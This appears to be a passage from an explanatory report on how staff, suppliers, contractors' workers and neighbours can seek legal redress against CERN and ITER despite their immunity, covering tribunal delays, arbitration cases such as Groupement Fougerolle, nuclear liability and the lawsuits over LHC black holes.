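All complainants face long delays. The seven CERN judgments of 2024 came on average three years and three months after the first filing, partly because of the tribunal's workload. SUEPO, the staff union of the European Patent Office (EPO), complains in *Managing the ILO Administrative Tribunal's workload* that new organisations keep joining although the tribunal gets no extra judges or sessions. Cases from the EPO account for more than a fifth of all judgments, so labour disputes there may lengthen the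 wait for CERN employees.

Late judgments are also less useful. Union Syndicale's *The Ruling that Redefines Eurocontrol's Evaluation Rules* describes how an employee of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, contested his performance rating for 2019. The tribunal ruled for him in July 2026, fourteen months after he died. His superiors had left by then, so nobody could redo the evaluation. His widow received 8,000 euros for legal costs and 7,000 euros in damages, including 2,000 for Eurocontrol's slow handling of his internal complaint.

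Under the same judgment, however, an employee may go to the tribunal without waiting for a decision if the internal procedure has stalled and he has tried without success to move it forward.

Despite these weaknesses, the tribunal does sometimes rule against organisations, including the ILO, which hosts it. *Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization reverses ILO staff pay cut*, an article by the employers' federation IOE, reports that the ILO had to restore the salaries of its professional staff in Geneva and pay the difference since April 2018 with 5% interest. SUEPO's *EPO cases of the 133rd Session of the ILOAT* (2022) reports that, in one session in early 2022, the tribunal awarded more than 250,000 euros to a former EPO manager for institutional harassment and ordered the EPO to reinstate a mother whom the EPO had wrongly accused of fraud.

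Staff can also defeat a general policy, though slowly. In the same session, the tribunal held that the EPO had violated freedom of association in 2014 by letting its president set the detailed rules for staff committee elections, according to Kluwer Patent Blog's *ILOAT* (2022). The rule was by then more than seven years old. USF says such challenges have become harder because employees now have to wait until a general decision harms them individually and then file their own appeals. This increases the number of cases, and some rules about governance may never harm any one employee enough to reach the judges.

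Human rights law determines whether a labour tribunal with these strengths and weaknesses is an adequate substitute for a national court. European judges have had to answer that question in other cases.

### CERN's reform of 2026

CERN's Staff Association had been asking for a reform since 2017, complaining of real or perceived conflicts of interest, slow procedures and the imbalance in legal help. A working group began in March 2020. *Report by the Chair of TREF, Sarah Verth, to the Finance Committee* (2025) states that TREF, a forum for the member states, management and staff, unanimously supported the resulting changes to the Staff Rules. The Staff Association also supported them. The changes were to take effect on 1 July 2026 if the CERN Council approved them, which it evidently did, since CERN later advertised the new posts.

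The most important change is that the appeals board and the disciplinary board now each have a chair and a deputy from outside CERN, who must have a law degree and know international civil service law. They sit with two CERN staff members. Current and former personnel cannot apply, and a chair cannot take a CERN job afterwards, which removes one reason to please management.

The Director-General appoints the chairs for three years, on the advice of a panel that includes the Staff Association, and can renew the appointment once. A chair who wants a second term therefore has some reason to avoid annoying the Director-General. But CERN pays chairs per case, and with only two to five cases a year across the two boards, the fees are unlikely to matter much to an established lawyer.

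The plan that Evrard and Salomon describe also makes the procedure clearer. The optional review becomes compulsory, former employees get access to internal justice, and the boards get written rules of procedure. A single unit is to investigate every kind of misconduct, which different bodies used to investigate under different rules. This might prevent flaws like those in the harassment investigation in Judgment 4900. CERN has also set up a secretariat to support the boards.

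The boards' advice is still not binding, so the Director-General can overrule the external chair. The plan also leaves out two of the Staff Association's proposals, collective appeals and professional legal help for employees at hearings. CERN cannot shorten the wait for the tribunal in Geneva, which is usually much longer than the internal appeal. The reform will probably help most if the better procedure persuades more people to accept the result without going to the tribunal.

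### ITER's job cuts

The dispute over staff cuts at ITER tests how much employees can do when their employer changes the rules. In June 2026, the ITER Council told the Director-General to reduce staff because it expected a shortfall of about 170 million euros a year. The initial estimate was a cut of 6–8%, or roughly 65 to 87 people. These details come from Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter of protest by three unions of European civil servants. The letter gives only the unions' side, and ITER says they have no standing to raise the dispute.

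According to the letter, the Council approved new staff regulations at the same meeting, effective 1 July. The new regulations reduced the notice period from six months to four and the maximum indemnity from twelve months' pay to eight. (Elsewhere, the letter says notice fell from nine months to three, but the dates it gives fit four.) For an engineer with twelve years of service, notice and indemnity together fell from 18 months' pay to 12. The new terms also applied to existing contracts, some of which ran until 2030.

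On 22 July, ITER wrote to the people whose jobs it intended to abolish and gave them five working days to respond. The letters did not identify which post ITER wanted to abolish. The final decisions followed on 31 July, and the contracts end on 30 November 2026.

If the unions' account is accurate, the strongest complaint is probably about the hearing. Staff can't easily defend a post without knowing which post is at issue, and the tribunal has repeatedly ruled against employers for procedural flaws. The complaint about the new terms looks harder to win. An organisation has to obey its rules until it changes them, but the ITER Council changed the rules before the Director-General applied the new terms. The staff would have to persuade the judges that staff had already acquired a right to the old terms.

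Even a strong case would not keep anyone in their job, because the tribunal will not suspend the dismissals. An engineer who files in early 2027 and waits as long as the CERN complainants did would get her judgment around 2030.

CERN publishes a summary of its staff disputes every year. ITER's human resources report has chapters on recruitment, turnover and sick leave but none on disputes, so outsiders can't easily learn how its cases end overall.

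### Whistleblowing

An employee who reports fraud or a safety problem needs a safe way to report it and protection from retaliation afterwards. CERN now has a Whistleblowing Policy, dated 24 February 2025, and a dedicated reporting line, which it says lets members of its community report suspected misconduct in good faith and with protection (CERN, 2025). The reform plan promised a confidential line and promised to protect people who use it from any form of retaliation.

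If a manager retaliates anyway, the employee has to use the existing procedures, which are weak against dismissal, the most serious sanction. The Director-General can dismiss somebody for "particularly serious misconduct" without consulting the disciplinary board. In November 2024, CERN dismissed a staff member on this ground for sending emails to many people connected with CERN and its member states. CERN describes the emails as defamatory and harmful, and they may well have been. But only the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal (ILOAT) can check this description independently, and only if the former employee files a complaint within 90 days.

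The tribunal has protected employees in comparable situations. It ruled for a director at the International Telecommunication Union who had been harassed as a whistleblower, according to FICSA's *Semi-Annual Review of ILO Administrative Tribunal Decisions*. The judges considered the breaches of due process so serious that only personal animosity could explain the decisions against the director. In 2018, the tribunal cleared two union leaders at the European Patent Office, which had accused them of disclosing confidential information and pressuring a colleague to continue a lawsuit. They received 30,000 and 25,000 euros in moral damages, according to Kluwer Patent Blog (2018).

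These rulings may soon matter at ITER. The unions say the letters about job cuts were strictly confidential and that employees could discuss them only with the Staff Committee and outside counsel. On 31 July, the Director-General sent all staff a message that explained the cuts and, the unions say, repeatedly mentioned possible disciplinary proceedings. ITER may have good reasons to keep individual letters private, but an engineer who wants to compare hers with a colleague's, to see whether ITER treated them alike, would have to risk a sanction before she could ask the tribunal whether that sanction was lawful.

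## What can suppliers, their workers and rejected applicants do?

A supplier with a contract can take CERN or ITER to arbitration, where private judges chosen for the case give a binding ruling. Subcontractors and workers on site can often sue only the company that hired them, and rejected bidders and job applicants often have no one to sue.

### How a supplier brings a claim

Under CERN's (2023) General Conditions of Contracts, CERN and the supplier first try to settle a dispute amicably. If they fail, three arbitrators decide it in Geneva, in English, under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation in Paris that administers commercial arbitration. Each side normally nominates one arbitrator, and the ICC's arbitration body appoints the third, who presides. According to *Revised General conditions of CERN Contracts and Invitations to tender* (Hahnel-Borgeaud,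 2023), CERN adopted these rules to align its terms with those of ITER and two other European science organisations.

The arbitrators apply the wording of the contract first and use Swiss law only where the contract is unclear or doesn't cover the issue. Neither side may show the award to a third party without the other's written approval, so a supplier can't easily find out how CERN's earlier disputes ended.

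Suppliers have little room to negotiate these terms. CERN's *Legal data bank*, a guide for its buyers, instructs them to explain CERN's immunity to any bidder who wants the contract to refer to their national law. If the bidder insists, CERN may treat the bid as non-compliant.

ITER's treaty permits arbitration clauses but does not require them. The ITER Organization says that all its contracts include one, which sends disputes to bodies such as the International Chamber of Commerce. Grammatico-Vidal notes that national law can also apply to an ITER contract if ITER has accepted a clause saying so.

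Arbitration suits large disputes better than small ones. The ICC has a faster procedure for smaller claims, usually with a single arbitrator, but CERN's terms exclude it unless both sides agree otherwise in writing. If CERN owed a caterer CHF 20,000, three arbitrators would probably cost more than the unpaid invoice.

CERN has less need of arbitrators to collect what it thinks a supplier owes, because it can deduct the money from the supplier's next invoice. If CERN has required a bank guarantee, the bank must pay on CERN's first written request, without proof that the supplier broke the contract. If the two sides disagree about whether a delivered part is faulty, either can call in an independent expert, whose report binds both. But if they cannot agree on an expert, CERN appoints one.

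Guarantees of this kind are common in large contracts, and a supplier can start an arbitration to get the money back. But the supplier must advance the costs and keep working on the contract while it waits.

A supplier that wins an award against CERN depends largely on CERN's willingness to pay it, because CERN's agreements do not let creditors seize its property. CERN has a good reason to pay, since firms would otherwise stop bidding or raise their prices.

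### Groupement Fougerolle v. CERN

The best-known dispute between CERN and a supplier was about the tunnel that now houses the Large Hadron Collider. In February 1983, CERN hired Groupement Fougerolle, a consortium of five construction companies from France, Italy, Spain, Germany and Switzerland, to dig the 27-kilometre ring for an earlier accelerator. The consortium had 48 months to dig it, 60 to 150 metres underground. The work ran into difficulties from the start. The consortium brought in subcontractors and asked CERN for more money, but the two sides could not agree on the amount. In May 1986, the consortium began an arbitration and claimed CHF 430 million.

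CERN's terms at the time provided for an ad hoc tribunal, which the parties set up for a single case without an institution like the International Chamber of Commerce to administer it. If the parties could not agree on the third arbitrator, the president of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal appointed one. The arbitrators applied CERN's contract terms first, then two sets of building-industry standards, and Swiss contract law last.

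The terms called for an award within three months of the third arbitrator's appointment, unless both sides agreed to extend the deadline. The award came in December 1991, more than five years after the consortium began the case. The arbitrators ordered CERN to pay CHF 44.6 million, about a tenth of the claim, plus interest, for the cost of speeding up the work. They refused to consider the cost of the subcontracted work, which the consortium put at CHF 28.3 million.

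The consortium asked the Swiss Federal Tribunal, the country's highest court, to annul the award. CERN invoked its immunity, and in December 1992 the court declared the appeal inadmissible. The published ruling is titled *Schiedsgerichtsbarkeit und gerichtliche Immunität einer internationalen Organisation*.

The judges first held that CERN's immunity was absolute, even for a building contract. In Switzerland, foreign states have immunity for public acts but not for commercial ones, so a builder can sue an embassy that does not pay him. The judges refused to apply this distinction to CERN because its immunity comes from a treaty rather than from general international law, and because, unlike a state, it has no territory of its own.

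The court then held that an international organisation, unlike a state, does not give up its immunity by agreeing to arbitrate. A national court can review an organisation's arbitration only if the organisation waives its immunity, its headquarters agreement allows the review, or it has accepted that a national law governs the arbitration. CERN met none of these conditions. Its terms mentioned the Zurich code of civil procedure only as a way to fill gaps, and the parties had replaced even that with general principles of procedure.

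CERN had written an arbitration procedure into its terms, and the judges held that this fulfilled its promise to Switzerland to provide a way of settling private disputes. They did not examine whether the procedure had served the consortium well, because that would have meant reviewing the award.

The Swiss Federal Tribunal's *Arrêt du 2 juillet 2004* (2004) summarises legal scholars' objections to the decision. Walter Habscheid argued that the ruling denied CERN's contractors all legal protection, contrary to the headquarters agreement. This seems exaggerated, since the consortium won CHF 44.6 million. Emmanuel Gaillard argued that an organisation that accepts arbitration must, in good faith, also accept the court procedures connected with it, as a state does.

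Gaillard's argument is harder to answer. The consortium had agreed in its contract that the award would be final, and companies often give up the right to appeal against an arbitrator's mistakes. But courts can normally still annul an award if, for example, one of the arbitrators took a bribe. Under the 1992 reasoning, a supplier could not ask a Swiss court to do even that unless CERN waived its immunity. CERN might also be unable to challenge an award against it, because the judges doubted whether they could hear its appeal even if it gave up its immunity.

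CERN's switch to ICC arbitration may give suppliers a new argument, because the judges relied heavily on the old procedure being ad hoc. But a Swiss court would probably refuse again, because CERN now offers arbitration "without prejudice to" its international legal status, and under its terms nothing in the contract waives its immunity.

### The subcontractors' claims

The consortium spent another 17 years trying to recover the cost of the subcontracted work. The first arbitrators had rejected this part of the claim because CERN had carefully avoided any direct link with the subcontractors, who were not parties to the case. The consortium had also never made clear whether it was claiming its own extra costs or the subcontractors' losses.

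After losing in court, the consortium had six subcontractors transfer their claims to it and began a second arbitration in August 1993. Four years later, the new arbitrators held that they had no jurisdiction, because CERN's arbitration clause covered only disputes under contracts that CERN had signed. A majority added that Article 24 of the headquarters agreement still required CERN to choose some way of settling the dispute. The consortium asked for a third arbitration, but CERN refused this and any other procedure.

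The consortium then asked the Swiss government, the Federal Council, to compel CERN to arbitrate. The Council sided with CERN in *JAAC 68.78* (2004), holding that Article 24 does not oblige CERN to arbitrate every claim, because CERN must be able to protect itself from malicious or unjustified ones. The consortium had already paid the subcontractors in full, so the subcontractors had no claims left to transfer. The consortium could have claimed these payments as its own costs in the first arbitration, but it lost that chance through bad strategy.

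The Federal Tribunal rejected an appeal in July 2004. In September 2009, more than 23 years after the first request for arbitration, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared the companies' application inadmissible in *Eiffage S.A., et autres c. Suisse* (2009). It agreed that the companies' own strategy was to blame. It also held that private companies cannot rely on Article 24, because the headquarters agreement is a treaty between Switzerland and CERN.

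The consortium seems to have been treated fairly. Its members were five large companies with good lawyers, they had a full chance to present this claim, and the first arbitrators said they would have rejected it anyway because the subcontracts were not in the file. But the reasoning could hurt people with better claims. If CERN considers a claim unfounded, it can refuse to offer any procedure, and the claimant then needs the Swiss government to object. The government has wide discretion over whether to help, and the Federal Council examined only whether its foreign ministry had acted arbitrarily.

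Subcontractors today are in a similar position. They can sue the main contractor in a national court, but that is of little use if the contractor is bankrupt. CERN's terms allow it, but do not require it, to perform a defaulting contractor's obligations to a subcontractor, presumably including payment. Contractors must also tell their subcontractors that commercial disputes go to arbitration rather than national courts. The wording leaves it unclear whether a subcontractor could start arbitration against CERN itself.

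### Bidders and job applicants

A firm that loses a CERN tender has no contract, but it may still be able to rely on an arbitration clause, because CERN's conditions for bidders have included one. *General Conditions of CERN Invitations to Tender & General Conditions of CERN Contracts* (Jacobs, 2018) lists arbitration among the key topics of those conditions. But CERN may well have signed with the winner before three arbitrators could rule, so the loser could probably hope for compensation at best.

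A firm that CERN excludes before the tender may have no arbitration clause to rely on. In March 1998, the tunnel consortium asked CERN to arbitrate its exclusion from the pre-qualification for civil engineering work on the Large Hadron Collider. CERN refused. The consortium raised this refusal in its appeal to the Swiss Federal Tribunal in 2004, but told the judges almost nothing about the pre-qualification procedure, so they declined to consider the point and left open whether CERN may refuse to arbitrate such a complaint.

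The ITER Organization describes dispute procedures for its members, staff and contractors, but mentions none for bidders or job applicants. It may have an internal complaints procedure for them, but an outside judge would protect them better.

Many firms that work for ITER never deal with the ITER Organization, however, because the members buy most of the components themselves. Europe buys its share through an EU body called Fusion for Energy. A firm that loses a Fusion for Energy tender can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Firms that make parts for the same reactor can therefore have very different rights, depending on who placed the order.

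Job applicants are probably worse off than bidders. The ILOAT hears complaints about the terms of an appointment, and an outside applicant has no appointment. The man who won against CERN in 2010, after it had considered him for only one of six posts, could go to the tribunal because he had worked at CERN. An outside candidate treated the same way would probably have to persuade CERN to offer a special procedure, such as arbitration. A rejected applicant to the European Patent Office raised this problem at the European Court of Human Rights in *Klausecker v. Germany*.

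### Contractors' employees on the site

Cleaners, crane operators and others who work at CERN for outside firms are not CERN employees. Under CERN's contract terms, each firm alone directs its workers and is responsible for them, and the workers must not give the impression that they work for CERN. If a firm underpays a worker or dismisses her unfairly, she can sue it in an ordinary labour court, because the firm has no immunity.

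A supplier's worker may first have to find out which country's law applies. On CERN's Meyrin site, a plumber could work on both sides of the French-Swiss border in one morning. *Working on the CERN Site* (CERN, 2023), a guide for outside firms, requires them to follow applicable national law as well as CERN's own rules, and has special provisions for firms that work in both countries. It refers to the "foreseeable preponderant share of the activities", which suggests that the law of the country where most of the work is likely to happen governs the whole job, so that the plumber's rights don't change whenever he crosses the border. This matters to workers because wages are much higher in Geneva, while French law gives more protection against dismissal.

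A labour court can do less for a worker when the decision came from CERN. CERN may bar any contractor's employee whose presence it considers "undesirable", and the contractor bears the consequences. Suppose CERN withdraws an electrician's access after she argues with a CERN engineer, and her employer dismisses her because it has no other work for her. She can challenge the dismissal in court, but the judge cannot order CERN to let her back in, and her employer can argue that it had no choice.

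Accidents raise a similar problem, because CERN controls many of the dangers on the site. It operates the accelerators and provides outside workers with radiation dosimeters. A contractor's employee injured by CERN's negligence cannot sue CERN in court unless it waives its immunity, but he may have a claim against his employer or its insurer. The employer can then try to recover the money from CERN through arbitration, which the worker cannot start himself, but this only works if national law makes the employer liable. The contract requires each side to compensate the other for losses it causes, including those from injury and death, and the usual cap on liability does not apply to injuries.

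A worker's legal position at ITER depends on how he came to work there. According to Grammatico-Vidal, an engineer seconded to ITER by a member's domestic agency counts as ITER staff, whereas one who has a service contract with the agency does not and remains under ordinary law. ITER must observe French rules on health and safety at work, so the engineer under ordinary law is covered by the same safety standards as on any French building site. If ITER breaks them, however, he cannot sue it without a waiver of its immunity.

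Agency workers have tried to get around this by arguing that the organisation was their real employer. In *Beer and Regan v. Germany* (1999), temporary workers supplied by a staffing company to the European Space Agency (ESA) in Darmstadt claimed in the German courts that they had become ESA employees under German law. The courts upheld ESA's immunity. According to the Swiss Federal Tribunal's summary of the case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted this because the workers could have gone to ESA's independent appeals board.

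This reasoning would be harder to apply at CERN, which does not open its complaints procedure to contractors' employees. Suppose a technician has worked there for ten years under three successive contractors, taking instructions from a CERN engineer every morning. If CERN were a private company, a French labour court might decide that it was his real employer. As it is, he could only take the contractor to court, perhaps for lending out its staff unlawfully.

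## What can a neighbour or any other outsider do about harm or danger?

Someone who lives near CERN or ITER usually has no contract with either, so she cannot start an arbitration as a supplier can. If the organisation damages her land or health, she has to ask it for compensation, and in most cases no court can make it pay unless it waives its immunity. Her best chance of stopping a project before it does any harm is to challenge the host state's permits in court, although no lawsuit has yet stopped one of CERN's colliders.

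### Compensation from CERN

CERN's Protocol lets CERN choose the procedure for damage claims, and gives arbitration and referral to a national court as examples. If blasting for a new tunnel cracked the walls of a house, CERN could therefore agree to let a local judge decide what it owes, but it would not have to. Agreeing would reduce CERN's independence only slightly, because a judgment about cracked walls has no effect on the research programme.

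Most people who live near CERN's machines are in the two host states, where their position is weaker. In Switzerland, the vaguer promise in the 1955 agreement applies. If CERN rejected a Geneva homeowner's claim and offered her no procedure for settling the dispute, she would have to ask the Swiss government to take up her case, as the tunnel consortium did.

Some evidence of how neighbours fared comes from the 1980s, when CERN built the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), whose tunnel the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) now uses. Almost 24 km of the tunnel lay in France, beneath several hundred plots of land. According to *Retour d'expérience sur le LEP et le LHC* (2026), CERN's review of both projects for a French public debate, many cases ended in an amicable agreement on land and compensation, and others went through more formal procedures.

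These payments were for land that the project needed. Compensation for accidental damage is harder to get, because the neighbour first has to prove that CERN caused the damage. The tunnel could have made a nearby well run dry, for example, since water carrying sand and clay flowed into it under the Jura mountains and stopped the work for a time. Before the digging, CERN's experts listed the local wells and springs and regularly measured the most important ones, and some measurements continued afterwards. If one ran dry, these records might well show whether the tunnel was to blame. But CERN's documents are inviolable, so a court could not order it to hand them over.

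CERN may rarely have needed a procedure for such claims. Before building LEP, it estimated that the collider would add at most 0.02 millisieverts a year to the radiation near the access points, compared with about 1 millisievert from natural sources in the region. This estimate is CERN's own, but French and Swiss authorities also measure radiation around the site. If serious claims have been rare, however, outsiders have little evidence of how fairly CERN would handle a large, disputed claim from a neighbour.

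### Compensation from ITER

ITER could do more serious damage, because its reactor will use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, as fuel. Article 15 of its founding agreement requires ITER to compensate people but does not waive its immunity.

Under the same article, ITER pays first from its annual operating budget and any insurance. If these are not enough, the members must consult each other so that ITER can pay "by seeking to increase the overall budget", according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union. The members must seek an increase but need not agree to one, and any increase requires unanimity. Member states are also not liable for ITER's debts merely because they are members. The promise is therefore least reliable after a large accident, when claims are most likely to exceed the operating budget and insurance.

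Another problem is that cancers caused by radiation can take decades to appear, so a neighbour might fall ill after ITER has ended its experiments and handed the reactor and a decommissioning fund over to France. After the handover, ITER will have no liability for the facilities unless it and France agree otherwise. This may not cancel its liability for an earlier release, but by the time the neighbour falls ill, ITER may be about to dissolve, and its members would have little reason to keep it going for a few claimants.

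If the decommissioning caused the harm, the neighbour could probably claim against France or a French operator. She might be better off than the victims of ITER's own accidents, because France has no immunity of this kind in its own courts.

### The gap in nuclear liability law

The *Paris Convention on Nuclear Third Party Liability* (1960) gives the neighbours of an ordinary French nuclear power station special rights. The operator has to pay for nuclear damage even if it did nothing wrong. It must have insurance or another financial guarantee, a single court hears all the claims, and foreign victims have the same rights as local ones. In return, the convention limits how much the operator has to pay and for how long, and makes the operator alone liable, so victims cannot sue its suppliers.

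Grammatico-Vidal, then head legal adviser of Agence ITER France, the French agency for the project, concluded in 2009 that the convention does not cover ITER. The convention applies to installations that use "nuclear fuel", which it defines as fissionable material such as uranium or plutonium. Fission splits heavy atoms, whereas ITER will fuse light ones. According to the convention's official commentary, as revised in 1982, including fusion did not seem possible or necessary because its applications were not yet clear.

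ITER's neighbours lose most by not having a court with the power to decide their claims. The Paris Convention would give them one, but Article 15 of the ITER Agreement does not. They also lose the convention's guarantee of insurance. Grammatico-Vidal writes that insurers refuse to cover nuclear damage outside a regime such as the Paris Convention, so ITER may be uninsured for the kind of accident its neighbours probably fear most. Losing strict liability, which spares victims from proving fault, may matter less, because French civil law also imposes liability without fault for some harm to neighbours.

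The gap could help victims in two ways. ITER's liability has no upper limit, although this helps little if nobody can enforce it. Victims may also be able to sue a supplier, whereas under the Paris Convention they could claim only against the operator. If a tritium leak came from a badly made valve, for example, a neighbour could sue the manufacturer in an ordinary court, since a private manufacturer has no immunity.

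Grammatico-Vidal suggested that it might be time to extend the convention to fusion. She expected that the convention's members could agree on an amendment, though it might take several years. ITER would also have to give up its immunity for nuclear claims, because otherwise the competent court could not hear them. It is unclear whether any of this had changed by 2026.

### An illustrative claim against ITER

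Suppose that ITER, which is still under construction, one day accidentally releases some tritium. A melon farmer a few kilometres away finds traces of it in his irrigation pond, a supermarket cancels its order, and he loses EUR 200,000.

| What the farmer needs | Who decides | Does it depend on goodwill? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the tritium came from ITER | French authorities can measure it independently, but ITER controls its own records | Partly |
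| ITER's acceptance that it is liable | ITER, under a "relevant law" that the agreement does not specify | Yes |
| Approval of the compensation arrangements | The ITER Council, unanimously | Yes |
| The money | ITER, from its budget or insurance; the Council, unanimously, if these are not enough | Yes |
| A court, if ITER refuses to pay | The ITER Council, which must unanimously agree to waive immunity | Yes |

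ITER has to obey French law on nuclear safety and the environment, including a 2006 act on nuclear transparency, so the farmer may have a right to some of its data, which could help with his proof. But if ITER withheld the data, he could not sue to obtain it.

The dispute would probably be about liability. ITER could argue that the tritium was far below any harmful level and that the farmer lost money because the supermarket overreacted. A French judge might agree with either side, but no judge would consider the question without a waiver.

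The Council's role in the third row is ambiguous. Under the agreement, the Council approves "the details of compensation arrangements", which could mean a general scheme that it adopts once. If so, ITER's managers could settle small claims without a vote. If instead the Council has to approve each settlement, any one of its seven members could block the farmer's payment.

ITER would quite likely still pay the farmer. Its founding agreement obliges it to give "special regard" to good relations with local communities, it needs French nuclear permits to keep operating, and EUR 200,000 is a small sum for a project of this size.

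After a larger accident, however, ITER might need more money from its members. If 500 farms each lost as much as he did, the total would be EUR 100 million. Voters in Provence would put pressure on European governments to contribute, but not on the governments of India or China, either of which could refuse.

A lawsuit against a supplier would avoid the Council, but the farmer would have to show that a particular part was defective. The best evidence would probably be in ITER's inviolable files.

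### The lawsuits over black holes

Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that could grow and swallow the Earth. Physicists had strong grounds to reject this, because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without doing harm. The lawsuits over this fear still show who could have stopped the collider if the fear had been justified.

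Opponents took the most direct route in 2008 and sued CERN in Switzerland. The case failed because of CERN's immunity, according to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Unless CERN waived its immunity, a Swiss court would have had to dismiss the case, however well founded the warning of danger was.

In Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy, the American laboratory Fermilab and CERN. Wagner had brought a similar case in 1999 over an accelerator on Long Island. It was hard to bring CERN before a court in Hawaii, so they relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. They argued that the act applied because the American government had helped to fund the collider.

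The court dismissed *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* on jurisdictional grounds, holding that American support did not make the collider a major federal project. Even a victory might have achieved little, because an American judge could have ordered the department to withdraw its money and staff but could not have ordered it to switch off a machine near Geneva. Johnson concluded that it was still unclear what kind of claim could force CERN to defend itself on the merits in an American court.

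In the most informative case, a German woman living in Zurich, about 220 km from CERN, sued the German government. She wanted it to use its rights as a CERN member to keep the collider at energies that older machines had already reached. Two administrative courts refused an urgent order, and in February 2010 Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), rejected her complaint as inadmissible.

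The judges still took the legal question seriously. They did not require her to complete a full trial first, because the collider would have reached the energy she feared before the trial was over. They also held that the greater the possible damage, the less probable it has to be before the state must act. Scientists must be able to practically rule out a disaster of apocalyptic proportions. If experts cannot fully exclude a plausible path to catastrophe, the state must take precautions, and if it is taking part in the dangerous activity, it must stop.

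This is a strict standard, but the complainant first had to show a danger. She was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report on phys.org. She relied partly on ideas that, by her own account, no scientist had published or worked out in detail. She also argued that the government had to disprove the warnings by experiment. The judges replied that people could then block any research by inventing a disaster to fit it.

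The court held that assessing the physics was the government's job and that judges should only check whether the government had done it properly. That seems sensible, since judges cannot settle a dispute between physicists, but much of the evidence may come from the organisation that wants to do the experiment. When a court in North Rhine-Westphalia later ruled out any danger from the collider, it relied on CERN's own safety reports of 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. This was a minor problem in that case because physicists elsewhere could check the argument about cosmic rays. It would be a bigger problem if only the organisation had the relevant data.

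The constitutional court also left open whether Germany has any duty to protect people from an international organisation to which it belongs. Even if it does, a victory would not have guaranteed a slower collider, because Germany had only one of 20 votes in the CERN Council, which usually decides by simple majority. The government could have kept its promise to the court and still been outvoted.

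Opponents also asked the European Court of Human Rights for an interim order, but CERN started the collider in 2008. The court can hear complaints only against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. CERN is not a state, so the court could at best have ordered some of CERN's member states to act.

### Girod de l'Ain and the land for LEP

Residents who opposed LEP in the 1980s had a more promising target, because CERN needed French land. The French authorities required an environmental impact study and a public inquiry. The government then issued a decree in May 1983 declaring the project of public utility, which allowed it to acquire land even from owners unwilling to sell.

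Opponents challenged the land acquisition in the French courts. The law report, *Girod de l'Ain and Others* (1990), lists several issues, including whether France could lease CERN more land for a new machine without first amending its agreements with CERN, and whether the impact studies were good enough. The expansion also raised the question of how far CERN's immunity extended, but immunity was less of an obstacle than in the Swiss case about black holes because the decree was an act of the French state.

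The challenge did not stop the collider, and the timing alone would have made that difficult. The court ruled on 25 July 1986, more than three years after the decree. CERN had hired the tunnel contractors before the decree, and the work was well under way by the time of the ruling. A judge who found a flaw in the impact study by then would have had to decide what to do about a half-built tunnel. Opponents of a future project would need a court to suspend the permit before digging starts.

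They also tried to persuade the public. Archives contestataires, a Swiss archive of protest movements, has documented the campaigns against LEP from 1981 to 1989 and against the LHC construction work from 1994 to 1999. LEP's opponents had common aims but acted separately. CERN held 173 information meetings in France and published a leaflet whose title translates as "No, LEP is not dreadful!"

It is hard to tell whether the protests changed anything. CERN moved the planned tunnel so that only about 3.4 km ran under the Jura, but according to its review, it did so because of the risk of fractured rock and water under pressure. The protests may at least have forced CERN to explain itself, since it used the leaflet to respond to fears about radiation, pollution and groundwater that had appeared in the press.

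### Objections to the Future Circular Collider

CERN hopes to build the Future Circular Collider in a ring of about 91 km under France and Switzerland, but the CERN Council has not yet made a final decision. In 2026, both host states held public consultations, which CERN's *The public consultation process for the Future Circular Collider (FCC) project* (2026) describes as part of the preparations for that decision.

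The French debate ran from 2 June to 1 October under the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), an independent authority that protects the public's right to take part in environmental decisions. CERN and RTE, which runs the French electricity grid, had referred the project to the commission. Residents could attend meetings, ask questions and submit position papers, which the commission put online (CNDP, 2026). CERN, RTE or the debate team had to answer the questions.

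The debate cannot block the project. CNDP's *Le projet du CERN* (2026), a presentation for one of the events, stresses that public debates are not referendums or polls. The commission reports the arguments without counting supporters and gives every contribution the same weight. One well-argued paper from a farmer can therefore matter as much as a hundred identical letters, and a large majority against the collider would have no formal effect. The timetable in CNDP's *Réunion Sciences et Société* (2026) schedules the commission's report for early December 2026. The next step, presumably a response from CERN and RTE, is due by early March 2027.

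Noé21 (2026), an environmental group in Geneva, says the collider project would produce 8.2 million cubic metres of loose rock and earth, which would cost between CHF 400 million and CHF 800 million to dispose of. It also complains that an introductory document for the debate does not mention that many residents are worried about the project or reject it. Noé21 is campaigning against the collider, so its figures deserve some caution, but CERN will have to say where the rock would go in any case.

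If the Council approves the collider, France will probably need another public inquiry and public-utility decree, as it did for LEP. French residents would then have a stronger legal tool, because they could object in the inquiry and challenge the decree in the administrative courts. If the commission's report records a question about groundwater that CERN has not answered properly, residents could cite it to argue that the impact study is inadequate.

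In Switzerland, the consultation ran from 18 May to 2 October, and outside guarantors oversaw it. It also came before any building permit. The canton of Geneva examined LEP under its own procedures, but a project of this size may also involve the federal authorities. Under Swiss law, neighbours can usually object to published plans and then appeal to a court, but those who miss the objection deadline may lose the right to appeal.

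Residents may have more influence through their own governments than through the courts. France and Switzerland have only two of the 25 votes in the CERN Council, but CERN cannot dig the tunnel without their land and permits. This gives each of them something close to a veto until construction begins.

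## Can police, labour inspectors and nuclear regulators enter the sites and enforce the law?

Police officers need the Director-General's consent to enter a building at CERN or ITER. Nuclear and labour inspectors have much better access to ITER, because its members agreed that the project would obey French safety law. CERN instead agrees its safety rules with France and Switzerland. In 2022, the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER start welding its reactor vessel together, and ITER still did not have permission at the end of 2025.

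### Police and prosecutors

If Geneva police chased a thief into a CERN workshop, they would have to stop at the door and ask for consent to enter. The Protocol's ban on sheltering wanted people mainly concerns countries other than the two host states, but CERN would be very unlikely to treat a fugitive in Geneva differently, and a guard would probably let the officers in within minutes.

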